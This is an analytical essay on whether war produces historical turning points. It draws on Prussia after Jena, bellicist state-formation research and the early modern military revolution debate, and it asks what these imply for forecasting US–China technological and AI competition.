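# War as a driver of historical turning points, and what it implies for forecasts of great-power technological competition

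## The claim that war turns history, and the terms it needs

Many historians and social scientists hold that war has produced the great turning points of history more than trade, ideas or disease have. One well-known version is the sociologist Charles Tilly's thesis that war made the modern state. The same view can also support a forecast: if a leading power fought a war and proved technologically inferior, its defeat would mark the passing of its leadership to a rival. Today the forecast concerns the United States and China, and above all their competition in artificial intelligence.

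### Two historians, two strengths of claim

The historian Margaret MacMillan makes a cautious version of the general claim in *War: How Conflict Shaped Us* (2020). She calls war "one of the great forces" in human development and lists it beside geography, resources, economics, ideas and social and political change. Much of her case rests on counterfactuals. She argues that the world would be different if the Persians had beaten the Greek city-states, if the Incas had crushed Pizarro's expedition, or if Hitler had won the Second World War, though she grants that we can only guess by how much. Wars make some outcomes possible and rule out others. The Ottoman army that besieged Vienna in 1529 might have brought the centre of Europe into a Muslim empire, but its failure ended that possibility.

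In the book, MacMillan describes war and society as so intertwined that neither can count as the cause of the other. She does not say that war is the main cause of social change. In *Oxford Professor Margaret MacMillan Reveals How War Has Shaped Human History* (2020), a summary for her publisher, she repeats that strong central governments and the capacity to make war grew together, and that it is impossible to tell which drives which. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *John B. Hurford Memorial Lecture With Margaret MacMillan* (2020), she contrasted wars with great currents such as geography, demography and pandemics, which battles do little to alter, and said that only some wars change the course of history. Her counterfactuals fit this position because they only compare one outcome of a war with another. They support the claim that it matters who wins, but cannot show that war has mattered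 more than trade or disease.

The American military historian Williamson Murray went further in *War and the West*, a 2007 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. According to the abstract of a later version, armed conflict has framed the outline of the last two thousand years. Murray argues that nobody looking at the world in 1450 would have picked Western Europe, disunited and almost always at war with itself, to dominate other civilisations, and that this constant fighting supplied the competition that drove Europeans forward. In his account, the decisive steps were four "military-social revolutions", which remade the state and society along with the army: the rise of the modern state in the seventeenth century, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, and the merging of the last two on the battlefield from the American Civil War onward. Murray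 (2021) still held to this scheme.

Even so, the essay gives weapons a smaller role than a reader might expect. In Murray's account, Rome won through training and discipline. European weapons hardly changed between 1700 and 1815, and Wellington's infantry carried a musket much like the one Marlborough's men had used a century earlier. Britain's great advantage over France in the eighteenth century came from a modern system of public finance. Industry helped defeat Napoleon mainly by paying for the subsidies that held together the coalitions against him.

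Murray also classifies the Industrial Revolution as a military-social revolution, although by his own account it changed production first and battlefields only half a century later. Including such changes makes war look like the source of developments that began elsewhere. Neither Murray in his essay nor MacMillan in her book claims that a power defeated because of inferior technology must lose its leadership, and neither offers a rule for forecasting.

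### Terms

A *great power* is a state strong enough to matter in the military balance of the whole international system. *Hegemony* is the leadership of an international system, regional or global, by one state that largely sets its rules. Most great powers never hold it. A *hegemonic transition* is the passing of that leadership from one state to another, with or without war. The political scientist Robert Gilpin tied such transitions closely to great wars, but MacMillan, as the Asian Century Institute's *About war* (2025) summarises her, points to a case that fits this view poorly, in which Britain did not contest the passage of leadership to the United States.

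A *turning point*, or inflection point, is a period after which the direction or pace of political or economic development differs lastingly from before. *Turning points* (2008), an essay on how historians use the idea, divides it into a persistent state of affairs, a singular event, and a new persistent state. People living through the event cannot know whether they are at a turning point, because they cannot yet see whether the change will last. Anyone who names a future defeat as the mark of a transition must therefore predict both that the defeat will happen and that what follows will last.

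*Technological inferiority* here means having worse weapons and supporting systems in the field than the enemy. This is different from being behind in research or being less skilled with equally good equipment, and a country can have any one of these problems without the others. Researchers had discovered penicillin, one of MacMillan's examples, before the Second World War, but production cost too much until the war made the expense seem worthwhile. A country could have led that research and still had no penicillin to give its wounded. Similarly, a country can have a prototype weapon in a laboratory without having an army equipped with thousands of them, spare parts and trained crews.

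Skill is harder to see from outside. Murray attributes German tactical and operational superiority in 1939–40 to a rigorous, honest study of the battlefields of 1918. The British and American air forces had little interest in the previous war, and he thinks most of their units contributed less to the early battles than they could have. He explains these results by what officers had learned, but someone who knew only the results might easily have credited better tanks and aircraft.

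### Cause, acceleration and revelation: Prussia after Jena

A war can cause a change that would not have happened otherwise, speed up a change already under way, or reveal a change that had already happened but that few people had noticed. Historians have read Prussia's defeat by Napoleon in 1806 in all three ways.

On 14 October 1806 the French routed the Prussian army in battles at Jena and nearby Auerstedt. Napoleon paraded through Berlin before the month was out, and the Peace of Tilsit in 1807 cut Prussian territory by nearly half, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Battle of Jena on October 14, 1806*. In the reforms that followed, the October Edict of 1807 set out to free peasants from legal subjection and open the land to market farming, and an ordinance of 1808 gave the towns self-government. Five specialised ministries replaced a muddled central administration,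 and from 1810 anyone who paid the new tax could enter a trade. Military reformers attacked both the nobles' monopoly on officer posts and the beating of soldiers.

The obvious reading is that the defeat caused all this. The historian Thomas Nipperdey opened his history of nineteenth-century Germany with the words "In the beginning was Napoleon", quoted in Martin Rink's account of the wars of liberation. Simms (1999) gives more specific support in *Reform in Britain and Prussia, 1797-1815*, finding that Prussian reformers before 1806 concentrated on repairing the machinery of government and gradually loosening the social order. Radical demands for total renewal and a constitution came only after the army had collapsed.

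Soefje (2025), in *Battle of Jena*, makes the case for acceleration from the essays and memoranda of Prussian officers. Every army reform of 1807–13, he argues, had come up in discussion before the battle, and the king had already accepted some of them:

- Colonel Massenbach proposed a modern general staff, a body of trained planners, as early as 1795, and the king approved it in November 1803.
- The future war minister Boyen won an essay prize in 1804 for arguing that a third of the line infantry should learn to fight as skirmishers, in open order.
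- Scharnhorst, the leading reformer, pressed from 1801 for divisions that combined infantry, cavalry and artillery. The king agreed in 1806, with the campaign already begun, and the army had to reorganise on the march, in some confusion.

Civil reform had also begun before the defeat. Schulze (1999), in *The Prussian Reformers and their Impact on German History*, lists the General Land Law of 1794, the end of serfdom on the royal domains and the first changes to taxes and tariffs from 1804. In his account, the defeat stripped the estates (the privileged corporate orders, above all the landed nobility) and the forces of tradition of their power to obstruct, which gave the educated officials who had waited for years their chance. Simms's evidence on the executive fits this pattern. Stein, Hardenberg and Altenstein, later the leading civil reformers, called for a council of ministers in the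 summer of 1806, months before the battle, and Hardenberg completed the change in 1810.

This evidence is limited. An idea in a military journal was still far from becoming law, and Soefje concedes that the reformers were never a majority of the officer corps and that the king turned most of them down. Saying that war accelerated the reforms assumes that they would have come anyway, only later. That is close to certain for the general staff, which existed on paper three years before the defeat, but doubtful for a mass army of citizens. The king and nobility feared that commoners who fought for the state would demand rights in it, and Soefje says that they held out even after Jena, until the losses of manpower under the Treaty of Tilsit left them no choice.

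The revelation reading of Jena appeared within weeks. The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher wrote to a friend in November 1806 that the old political order had been "a hollow appearance". Many later historians have agreed, describing an army that had fossilised after Frederick the Great. This argument risks being circular because, as Age of Revolutions' *Testing the Narrative of Prussian Decline* (2021) points out, the picture of decay rests mainly on the army's performance in 1806, which decay is supposed to explain. A claim of revelation therefore needs evidence from before the battle, and for Prussia that evidence is mixed. The historian Dennis Showalter argued in 1994 that the army had served Prussia well until then. It had beaten the French in almost every major engagement of the 1790s, which is why, on Soefje's account, so many sensible officers saw no need to copy them. If Jena revealed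 a weakness, much of it was probably recent and relative, because France had gone on fighting and improving during the eleven years in which Prussia was at peace.

Comparison with other states gives some evidence that the pressure of the French wars could bring about reform without a catastrophe. The German states allied with Napoleon carried out similar reforms, some of them earlier and more completely than Prussia did, as Schulze notes. Britain, which suffered no such collapse, had raised some 300,000 volunteers for home defence by 1803 and had begun to admit Irish Catholics to military service, although Simms finds no general plan of reform there like the Prussian one. He also warns that Britain and Prussia differed too much for the comparison to work as an experiment. In *Explaining German Economic Modernization*, Kopsidis and Bromley (2021) deny that any single person or group, including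 Napoleon and the reformers, brought about the economic change. They trace German industrialisation to centuries of gradual institutional change, but still regard the Prussian agrarian reforms as a profound event.

Jena's effect seems to have varied from one reform to the next. It hastened the creation of the new ministries and much of the army's reorganisation. It probably caused the turn to a mass army, at least in that generation. The view that it revealed a long decay is much less convincing than it seemed in the winter of 1806.

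The case is also a poor match for the forecast about leading powers. Prussia was a great power but not a hegemon, so it had no leadership to lose. Nor was it technologically inferior in the sense defined above. Soefje lists the French advantages as skirmishers, assault columns, independent divisions, a strategy of destroying the enemy's army, and citizen soldiers, none of which is a weapon. Prussia also recovered. Paret's *The Cognitive Challenge of War* traces how analysis of the defeat, together with political and institutional decisions, led to victory over Napoleon within a decade. Schulze adds that the economic reforms later helped Prussia industrialise faster than Austria and so unite Germany under its own lead. An observer in 1807 could have correctly seen the defeat as a turning point and still wrongly forecast lasting decline.

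A forecaster needs different evidence for each of the three relations. If a defeat causes a transition, the forecast depends on whether the war happens and who wins it. If the defeat only accelerates a transition, peacetime trends already show the outcome, and the war affects its timing. If the defeat reveals a transition, leadership has effectively passed before the war starts, and a careful observer should be able to find signs of that in advance. Calling a defeat the "mark" of a transition suggests that it reveals one, but the examples that make the idea persuasive, such as a Persian or a German victory, are mostly about causes.

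### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the reasoning from military history to a forecast runs as follows.

1. War is the main agent of historical change.
2. Technology decides wars between great powers.
3. A leading power that loses a war through inferior technology loses its leadership.
4. Forecasts of technological competition should therefore treat such a defeat as the mark of a hegemonic transition.

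A person may accept any one of these claims and reject the next. Murray comes close to holding that war is the main agent of change, but his examples of Roman legions and unchanging muskets are evidence against the idea that technology generally decides who wins. MacMillan makes a weaker claim than Murray, treating war as one great force among several. Someone who believes that better weapons win wars could still doubt that a leading power must lose its position after a defeat. It may keep its economy, its allies and its capacity to learn. Prussia shows how much a state can do by learning, even after losing half its land.

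Even if every hegemon beaten through inferior technology did lose its leadership, a forecasting rule based on such defeats could still be wrong. Leadership might pass more often by other routes, as it did from Britain to the United States, and a forecaster who waited for a battlefield defeat would then miss most transitions. A forecaster might also wrongly attribute a loss of leadership to defeat when the leader's economy had already fallen behind, causing it to lose the war as well as a position it would have lost anyway.

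The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Ranking war above other causes requires a comparison across centuries and continents. Testing whether technology decides wars requires studying battles and campaigns, and separating the effect of weapons from the effects of skill and numbers. The only evidence of what happens to leading powers after defeat is the short record of such defeats. The forecast depends on the claim that a leading power defeated through inferior technology loses its position, and MacMillan and Murray, despite their range, offer little on that claim. The forecast does not strictly need the broader claim about war and history, because a defeat might end a hegemony even if trade or disease had shaped most of the past.

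## War and the making of states

Bellicist theory holds that war and preparation for war built the modern state. This makes the general claim about war specific enough to test, and researchers have tested it against records of borders, battles and taxes. The theory also bears on the forecast about defeated leaders, because an explanation of how war builds states should also explain what losing a war does to them.

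### The mechanism, from Hintze to Tilly

The German historian Otto Hintze proposed an early version of the theory at the start of the twentieth century. According to the encyclopaedia article *Otto Hintze*, he held that the state began as a military organisation and that army and state were at first "virtually identical". Charles Tilly made the idea famous in 1975 with the sentence "War made the state, and the state made war". *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) set out the mechanism and compared governments to protection rackets. A racketeer creates a threat and then charges people for reducing it, and Tilly thought that rulers who provoked wars and taxed their subjects for defence did much the same. In his account, rulers were trying to beat their rivals rather than build states, and the state grew as a by-product of paying for war.

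The process starts with the threat European states faced after about 1400, when rulers were building larger, more permanent and more expensive forces and a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear. Such forces cost far more than a king's own lands brought in, so he had to tax and borrow. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants at 12.5 per cent to continue his war against the emperor Charles V. The French national debt was 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue, when Louis XIV died in 1715.

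To raise taxes and loans, states in turn needed collectors, account keepers and courts. Tilly's general rule was that the costlier the activity, the more organisation it left behind. The rulers of Brandenburg-Prussia, which had few people, wanted an army to match those of its larger neighbours and ended up with an immense bureaucracy. The growth seldom reversed, because peacetime taxes and spending stayed higher after each war than before it. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

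Paying for war also changed who governed. Before the French Revolution, every European government relied on *indirect rule*, in which landlords and other local magnates ran the countryside for the king and kept much of the power. This was cheap but dangerous, because lords who could raise troops for the king could also raise them against him. In the 1620s Louis XIII, advised by Cardinal Richelieu, began to demolish the castles of rebel lords. *Direct rule*, through the state's own officials and police, came mostly after 1789. Throughout this period, states that could afford the more expensive armies took land from neighbours that could not, and the new land supplied money and men for the next war.

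If nothing had interrupted this loop, one state would have conquered all of Europe, as one state conquered its rivals in ancient China. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) describes how threatened states held conquerors back by strengthening their own armies or forming alliances, and how distance and mountains slowed conquest. The resulting balance could last a long time, but a change in weapons technology could upset it. Tilly adds that from 1648 at the latest, the European states met at the end of each major war to bargain over the boundaries and rulers of those who had fought.

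Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". He developed the argument most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), where he distinguished two paths. In regions with few cities, rulers used force to extract men and supplies from an agricultural population, and they built bulky administrations to do it. Prussia and Russia took this path. In regions full of cities and merchants, rulers could borrow money and buy soldiers. Holland took this path and raised high taxes with a small administration. France combined the two. States with both a large rural population and capitalists to borrow from eventually gained the advantage, because they could keep standing armies.

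A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) argues that this book contradicts the popular summary of Tilly as "more war, more state". War could also weaken a central government, depending on which social classes the government had to bargain with. This makes the theory more believable but harder to refute, since it can explain both wars that strengthened states and wars that wrecked them. As the post accepts, the fair test is war's net effect across Europe.

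### Three centuries of European borders

Cederman and colleagues tested the outward half of the theory, the growth of territory. They matched 346 wars between states with maps of European borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790. To measure how far the land had come together under a few rulers, they squared each state's share of the total area and added up the results:

*C* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is the share held by state *i*. The index is the chance that two randomly chosen places lie in the same state. It equals 1 for a single empire and comes close to 0 if every village is sovereign.

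Suppose a system has four states, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the land. The index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the largest state conquers the smallest, the shares become 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the index rises to 0.38. If instead the smallest state breaks up into ten states of 1 per cent each, the number of states rises from four to thirteen, but the index falls only to 0.291.

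In Europe the index rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is equivalent to going from about eleven states of equal size to a little over four. Europe therefore became much more concentrated, even though the number of states fell only from 263 to 215 and a great many tiny ones survived.

Concentration could have risen without war, so Cederman and colleagues also sorted each state's territorial gains by whether they were related to war. They counted a gain as war-related only if the states gaining and losing the land had fought on opposite sides during or just before the transfer. This leaves out land that a weak state gave up under threat, so it probably understates the role of force. Even so, war accounts for most of Prussia's growth from the mid-seventeenth century and most of Russia's from the mid-sixteenth. The Habsburgs owed much of their early growth to marriage, but later conquered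 huge territories from the Ottomans.

France fits less well. Between 1490 and 1790 it gained somewhat more new land in peace than in war. The peaceful gains included Lorraine, as well as Corsica, which it bought from Genoa. Force would look more important if the count began in the early fifteenth century, before the French crown had driven out the English.

Across all the states, larger ones gained more land than smaller ones, and the advantage of size was much greater in wartime. The evidence that conquest led to further conquest was weaker. States that had already gained land through war tended to gain more in later wars, but this effect became too small to distinguish from zero once Cederman and colleagues added country fixed effects, which compare each state only with itself at other times. Prussia may thus have kept winning because of some lasting characteristic, rather than because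 each conquest helped it make the next. When the researchers looked instead at pairs of states, with more than three million observations, the effect remained after a similar control for each pair's lasting features.

The evidence about losers is weaker. States generally lost more land in wartime than in peacetime, but in the analysis of whole countries, earlier losses in war did not reliably predict later ones. Only the analysis of pairs of states showed the downward spiral that the theory predicts. Cederman and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate cause from effect, since large states that had already conquered a great deal were more likely to start wars. But they found that peace treaties recorded a large majority of the war-related gains, which makes it unlikely that the wars and the transfers merely coincided.

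Concentration kept rising after 1790 and stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century. It fell when the multi-ethnic empires collapsed at the end of the First World War and has declined since, apart from a brief peak during the Second. After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, it stood at 0.17, a level last seen in the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism and international norms against conquest may explain the decline. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that the winner of a war between present-day powers will absorb the loser's land and taxpayers.

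### Towns, trade and the Church

The border maps in that study came from the political scientist Scott Abramson, who had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from them. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), he found that the average European state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres. A few very large states accounted for the whole increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Small states also survived better than large ones, and he found no sign that the early modern change in weapons and armies had altered this.

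He attributes the pattern to trade. Before mass conscription, a rich town could hire soldiers, and in the fifteenth century Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. Commerce revived in a belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy. Towns there became wealthy enough to keep out would-be conquerors, while large states formed where there were few towns.

Small states might have encouraged the growth of towns, rather than towns encouraging small states. To address this, Abramson used climate shifts that made it easier or harder to grow cereals, and so to feed a town. He divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and estimated that doubling the urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state to a square. The method assumes that these shifts affected the number of states only through the size of towns. Abramson defends this assumption at length, but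 nobody can test it directly.

Much of the disagreement comes from which measure each side uses. The median gives a Rhineland abbey the same weight as France, while the concentration index gives the abbey almost none. The index is more useful for a question about great powers, because changes in the few largest states hardly affect the median. The two sets of findings on survival are also compatible. When Cederman and colleagues separated war from peace, they found that small states disappeared far more often than large ones in wartime, while the opposite was true in peacetime. Dynastic unions, for example, could end a state peacefully. Their main results held when they added measures of urban population. Trade and towns seem to explain why the middle of Europe stayed divided, and war better explains how the large states around it grew, which is close to what Tilly's two paths would suggest.

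The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse places the origins of the state earlier, in the Middle Ages. According to Dincecco's 2023 review essay, *New Perspectives on State Formation*, her book *Sacred Foundations* argues that the Catholic Church deliberately kept Europe divided to counter the Holy Roman Empire. The Church also gave kings their models for collecting taxes, organising courts and summoning parliaments. In her view, early modern warfare resulted from this medieval state-making rather than driving it.

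Dincecco replies that Europe might well have stayed divided without the Church, and that medieval rulers under greater military pressure were more likely to establish parliaments. He co-wrote the study behind the second point, so he is not neutral. But the two accounts can both be largely right. A ruler could have built a royal tax office because of war and modeled it on the Church. Grzymala-Busse's account does undermine the stronger claim that war alone made the state.

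### When money began to win wars

Medieval Europe and precolonial Bali were constantly at war, yet neither produced strong central states. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) proposes that war gives a ruler reason to build a tax system only if money wins wars.

In their model two rulers decide how far to centralise taxation, knowing that the winner of a war will take the loser's revenue. Once both have armed, a ruler gains from war if

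*p* × *σ* × (*R*₁ + *R*₂) > *R*₁

where *p* is that ruler's chance of winning, *σ* is the share of revenue that survives the fighting, *R*₁ is the ruler's own revenue and *R*₂ is the rival's.

Suppose the richer ruler collects 60 and the poorer one 40, and war destroys a tenth of the total, leaving 90 for the winner. If money hardly affects who wins and the chances are even, each side can expect 45 from fighting. The poorer ruler then wants to fight and the richer one stands to lose, so a full treasury mainly attracts attackers, and neither ruler has much reason to build one. If money matters so much that the richer side wins four times out of five, the richer side can expect 72 and the poorer side only 18.

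In this second world revenue is worth having, but some rulers find it too hard to raise. A ruler of a cohesive country can centralise easily, while a ruler of a divided one must first buy off or fight the local notables and may reasonably decide not to compete. All rulers in the model build up their states only when money matters even more.

Gennaioli and Voth compared these predictions with 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. The richer power won less than half the time before 1650, but after that it consistently won more often than its opponent, and its chances rose with its revenue advantage. In England, tax per person rose from the equivalent of about one and a half days' urban wages in 1500 to more than fifteen days' by the 1780s, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell slightly, from 1.7 to 1.5. After 1650 the tax burden fell in a third of the half-century periods observed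 for divided countries, compared with an eighth for cohesive ones.

The break at 1650 is less sharp than this suggests. The statistical estimates use at most 257 of the battles, and the estimate for the years before 1650 rests on only 38. The estimated effect of revenue rises from 0.45 to 0.62, a small change relative to the uncertainty in both figures, and the later figure meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Divided countries still built some state capacity, collecting more tax in periods when money mattered more in battle, though cohesive countries responded more than twice as strongly. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their model, and do not claim to have identified causes.

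If they are broadly right, the same rivalry that pushes a cohesive power to strengthen itself can leave a divided one further behind, even before either has lost a war.

### Victory and defeat in Latin America

The best-known challenge to the theory from outside Europe comes from Latin America. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that wars there were too rare and too limited to produce strong states, and that governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties instead of taxing their own people.

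The political scientist Luis Schenoni answers that this describes the twentieth century. In a summary of his work for the blog Broadstreet, he writes that in the nineteenth century, when the region's states took shape, Latin America had almost twice as many wars between states as Europe, and they lasted twice as long on average. He also finds that conflicts between states did not increase foreign loans or tariff revenue. Currencies lost value instead, which taxed the population through inflation, and coups and civil wars became twice as likely.

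Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* argues that the outcome of a war matters more for the state than the fighting does. During a war, both sides recruit, tax and hire officials. Victory vindicates the politicians and officers who did this, and they continue building up the state. Defeat discredits them and hands power to people who had opposed the war and the taxes. Schenoni regards this as a return to Hintze and Max Weber, who emphasized military success more than the elimination of weak states.

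His opening example is Paraguay, which in the 1850s was stable and prosperous and had a good school system. In Argentina, meanwhile, the rulers of Buenos Aires refused to accept the constitution. Paraguay fought Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870 and lost, although it had the more capable state and mobilised more heavily. By the end of the century Argentina's literacy rate was twice Paraguay's. The story is suggestive, but Paraguay's population also collapsed because of the war, and no change of politicians could have made up for that quickly.

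Schenoni provides stronger evidence by comparing railway mileage and government revenue per head in winning and losing states across the region. The two groups moved roughly in parallel before the wars, but the losers fell behind afterwards, and the effect lasted more than twenty years. Wartime destruction alone does not easily explain a gap that widens gradually, although lost land and trade could also cause damage slowly. Centeno himself had conceded part of the point in 1997, when he wrote that war had practically eliminated the state in Peru in the 1880s and in Paraguay after 1870, and had enlarged government in victorious Argentina and Brazil.

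The comparison depends on luck having decided many of these wars, because otherwise the losers might have been states already in decline. Schenoni says many were close. Gennaioli and Voth argue that money increasingly decided who won, but the effect they find still leaves room for luck. In their data, a substantial increase in the revenue gap (one standard deviation) raised the richer side's chance of winning a battle only from about 55 to 63 per cent.

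### What the theory implies for a defeated great power

The exceptions to Schenoni's rule matter most for the forecast about leading powers. Prussia in 1806 and Germany and Japan in 1945 suffered crushing defeats, yet all three rebuilt strong states. Schenoni explains that each soon had to mobilise against a new threat, and that Germany and Japan had the support of a victor that needed them on the front line of another conflict. The explanation for Prussia agrees with Soefje's account of why the king finally accepted a mass army.

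This defence of the theory is easy to make, since an enemy can be found for almost any state that recovers. But if it is correct, it weakens the case for expecting lasting decline in a defeated great power. Prussia, Germany and Japan were great powers, and great powers rarely lack rivals. The evidence for long decline comes from defeated states in Latin America, which were not great powers.

According to bellicist theory, losing a war could thus harm a leading power in two ways. The winner may take territory and its revenue, which was common in early modern Europe but is rare now. Defeat may also discredit the people and institutions that ran the war, even if the country loses no land. Schenoni's evidence gives reason to take the second danger seriously, although its severity depends on whether a new threat soon brings the state-builders back to power.

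In both cases, the reason for the defeat matters little. The state is open to the same loss of land and authority whether its army was beaten by better weapons or by bad luck. The theory also concerns *state capacity*, a government's ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions, rather than leadership among states. A hegemon might govern less effectively after a defeat and still lead if no rival were strong enough to replace it.

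## Military revolutions and the rise of European power

Weapons play little part in bellicist theory, because a ruler had to pay his soldiers whatever they carried. Historians of the early modern "military revolution" give weapons a much larger part. A *military revolution* is a change in warfare large enough to force changes in government and society. Some of these historians also use the idea to explain how a few small European states came to control much of the world. If they are right, a lead in military technology can change which powers dominate.

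### From muskets to the modern state

Michael Roberts, a British historian of Sweden, proposed the idea of a military revolution in a 1955 lecture at Belfast, which he published the following year. He dated the revolution to 1560-1660. *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (Parker, 1976) sets out his argument before criticising it.

Roberts's argument begins with firearms. Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army in the 1590s, and King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden a generation later replaced huge squares of pikemen with thin lines of smaller units that fired in salvos. Soldiers in these lines had to load, fire and march in unison, which they could learn only through long drill. Since the government had paid for this training, it no longer made sense to send the men home when a campaign ended, so armies became permanent. Commanders who could trust their troops not to run away then planned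 campaigns with several armies at once, which took far more men. Larger forces needed more taxes, more supplies and more officials. Black, in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, summarizes Roberts's conclusion that the new kind of warfare both allowed and forced rulers to build the modern state.

Parker found the first steps of this argument weak. Italian states had kept professional standing armies in the fifteenth century. The Spanish infantry, which Roberts had portrayed as backward compared with Maurice's troops, already served in companies of 120 to 150 men, and about 30 per cent of those at a muster in the Netherlands in 1571 carried firearms. Spanish infantry also routed the reformed Swedish army at Nördlingen in 1634. The most damaging problem is that armies had grown large before Maurice could have reformed them. Charles V besieged Metz with 55,000 men in 1552,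 before Maurice was born, and Spain's army in the Low Countries numbered 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice was six.

### Fortresses, credit and ships

Parker did accept that armies had grown enormously. His estimates for four states are as follows.

| Decade | Spain | France | Dutch Republic | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1470s | 20,000 | 40,000 | – | – |
| 1550s | 150,000 | 50,000 | – | – |
| 1590s | 200,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
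| 1630s | 300,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| 1650s | 100,000 | 100,000 | – | 70,000 |
| 1670s | 70,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 | 63,000 |
| 1700s | 50,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The last Spanish figure covers only Spain itself, not its other European territories. Parker estimates that, overall, both total forces and the numbers at major battles grew tenfold between 1530 and 1710. The estimate for battles depends on the starting point, because he counts 10,000 combatants a side at Pavia in 1525 but also says that the French king's army that year had about 30,000 men.

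He traces the growth to a change in fortification. By the mid-fifteenth century, cannon could bring down high medieval walls in a short bombardment, and in the 1480s Ferdinand and Isabella took almost 180 siege guns against the Moorish strongholds of Granada. Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls and projecting bastions, from which defenders could fire along the face of the wall. Guns could not easily breach these defences, so an attacker had to surround the town and starve it. Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, dates the first four-sided fortress of this type, at the papal port of Civitavecchia, to 1515. He writes that besieging armies grew to 40,000 or more, in addition to the troops needed to hold off a relieving force.

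Fortresses created a demand for soldiers, and the decline of the armoured knight had already made soldiers cheaper to equip. A pikeman's basic equipment cost little more than a week's wages. But armies stopped growing for about forty years before the 1580s because no government could yet pay, feed and control a larger force. An army of 50,000 on the march, for example, needed 50,000 loaves of bread a day.

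The Dutch were the first to solve the problem of how to pay for long wars. Their war with Spain cost an average of 13 million florins a year in the 1620s and 19 million in the 1640s, but their army did not mutiny in those decades, while unpaid Spanish troops mutinied regularly. The Dutch government always paid its interest on time, and in 1664 it could borrow a million florins in two days at 3 per cent. England adopted the same methods after 1689 and could then keep 90,000 men fighting overseas for years.

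The historian William McNeill focused on money in his own account, *The Pursuit of Power* (1982). In Song China, he argued, officials kept merchants and soldiers under firm control. No European ruler was strong enough to do that, so rulers had to hire soldiers from contractors and buy guns from private makers, who would sell to anyone. When a weapon improved, some rulers quickly bought it, and their enemies soon had to buy it too. Rulers paid their soldiers from taxes, the soldiers spent their wages in the towns, and the extra trade produced more taxes, so war and commerce could sustain each other for centuries.

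Parker's evidence supports part of this. Between 1631 and 1634, about 300 military contractors were raising troops in Germany alone, from minor gentry with a single company to Albrecht von Wallenstein, who supplied the emperor with whole armies. But Parker also thought that the growth of armies held back the economies of most countries that took part, and that it helped mainly neutrals. If so, McNeill's loop enriched arms dealers and some trading cities more reliably than it did the states that were fighting.

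Parker extended the argument to the sea and the rest of the world in a 1988 book, and restated it in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (Parker, 2022). In his account, Western Europeans combined heavy artillery, the new fortresses, sailing warships with many guns, and massed musket fire. Their states could claim less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500. By 1775 they could claim just over a third, and they dominated all the oceans.

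### One revolution or several

Three centuries is a long time for a revolution, and Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, argues that the most dramatic changes came earlier and in separate bursts. In the thirteenth century a knight's equipment cost about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. A crossbowman of the early fifteenth century could equip himself for about a fortieth of that. Common foot soldiers also learned to beat knights in open battle, as the English did at Crécy in 1346 against about three times their number. A ruler could then turn surplus farm workers into an army. Rogers calls this the infantry revolution. In the fifteenth century an artillery revolution gave besiegers the advantage, until the new fortresses took it away. The changes in military administration that Roberts had described came last.

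Rogers calls this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability or slow change interrupted by short bursts of rapid change. He explains the sequence by arguing that each revolution was an attempt to undo the imbalance left by the one before. On this view, military advantages are temporary. By Parker's dating, guns that could smash walls appeared in the 1430s and fortresses that could withstand them in the 1520s, so the attacker's advantage lasted less than a century even at the slow pace of the time. Murray draws the same lesson for the present, calling any immediate technical lead "a wasting asset".

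Murray and the historian MacGregor Knox made a different distinction in 2001, based on how much of society a change affects. John Morris gives their definitions in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A military revolution alters states and societies as well as armies. A *revolution in military affairs*, or RMA, is a cluster of new technologies, tactics, doctrines or forms of organisation that affects only the armed forces. Knox and Murray list five military revolutions in the West since about 1618:

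1. the creation of the modern state and modern military institutions in the seventeenth century
2. the French Revolution
3. the Industrial Revolution
4. the First World War, which combined the effects of the previous three
5. nuclear weapons and the ballistic missiles that carry them

Each revolution brought its own RMAs. Murray's examples include the telegraph and the railway in the American Civil War, and the precision weapons, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation that the United States used against Iraq in 1991. His 2021 list also has five revolutions, but their boundaries differ. The first now begins in the fifteenth century, and the fifth covers science, information technology and communications in general. Murray moved a starting date by two centuries, so the categories are a way of organising the past and cannot settle which changes mattered most.

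Knox and Murray suggest a test. They write that a battalion commander of 1918 could have understood the ideas behind the fighting of 1940 or even 1991, but a commander of 1914 would have been bewildered by the fighting on the Western Front four years later. The test is helpful, but it measures change in battle, so it detects revolutions in military affairs (RMAs) better than changes in society.

This distinction matters for forecasting because a lead that rests on a military revolution should last longer than one that rests on equipment. An army can often buy or copy a new weapon, but copying a change in society is harder, as Prussia's long resistance to a mass army on the French model showed.

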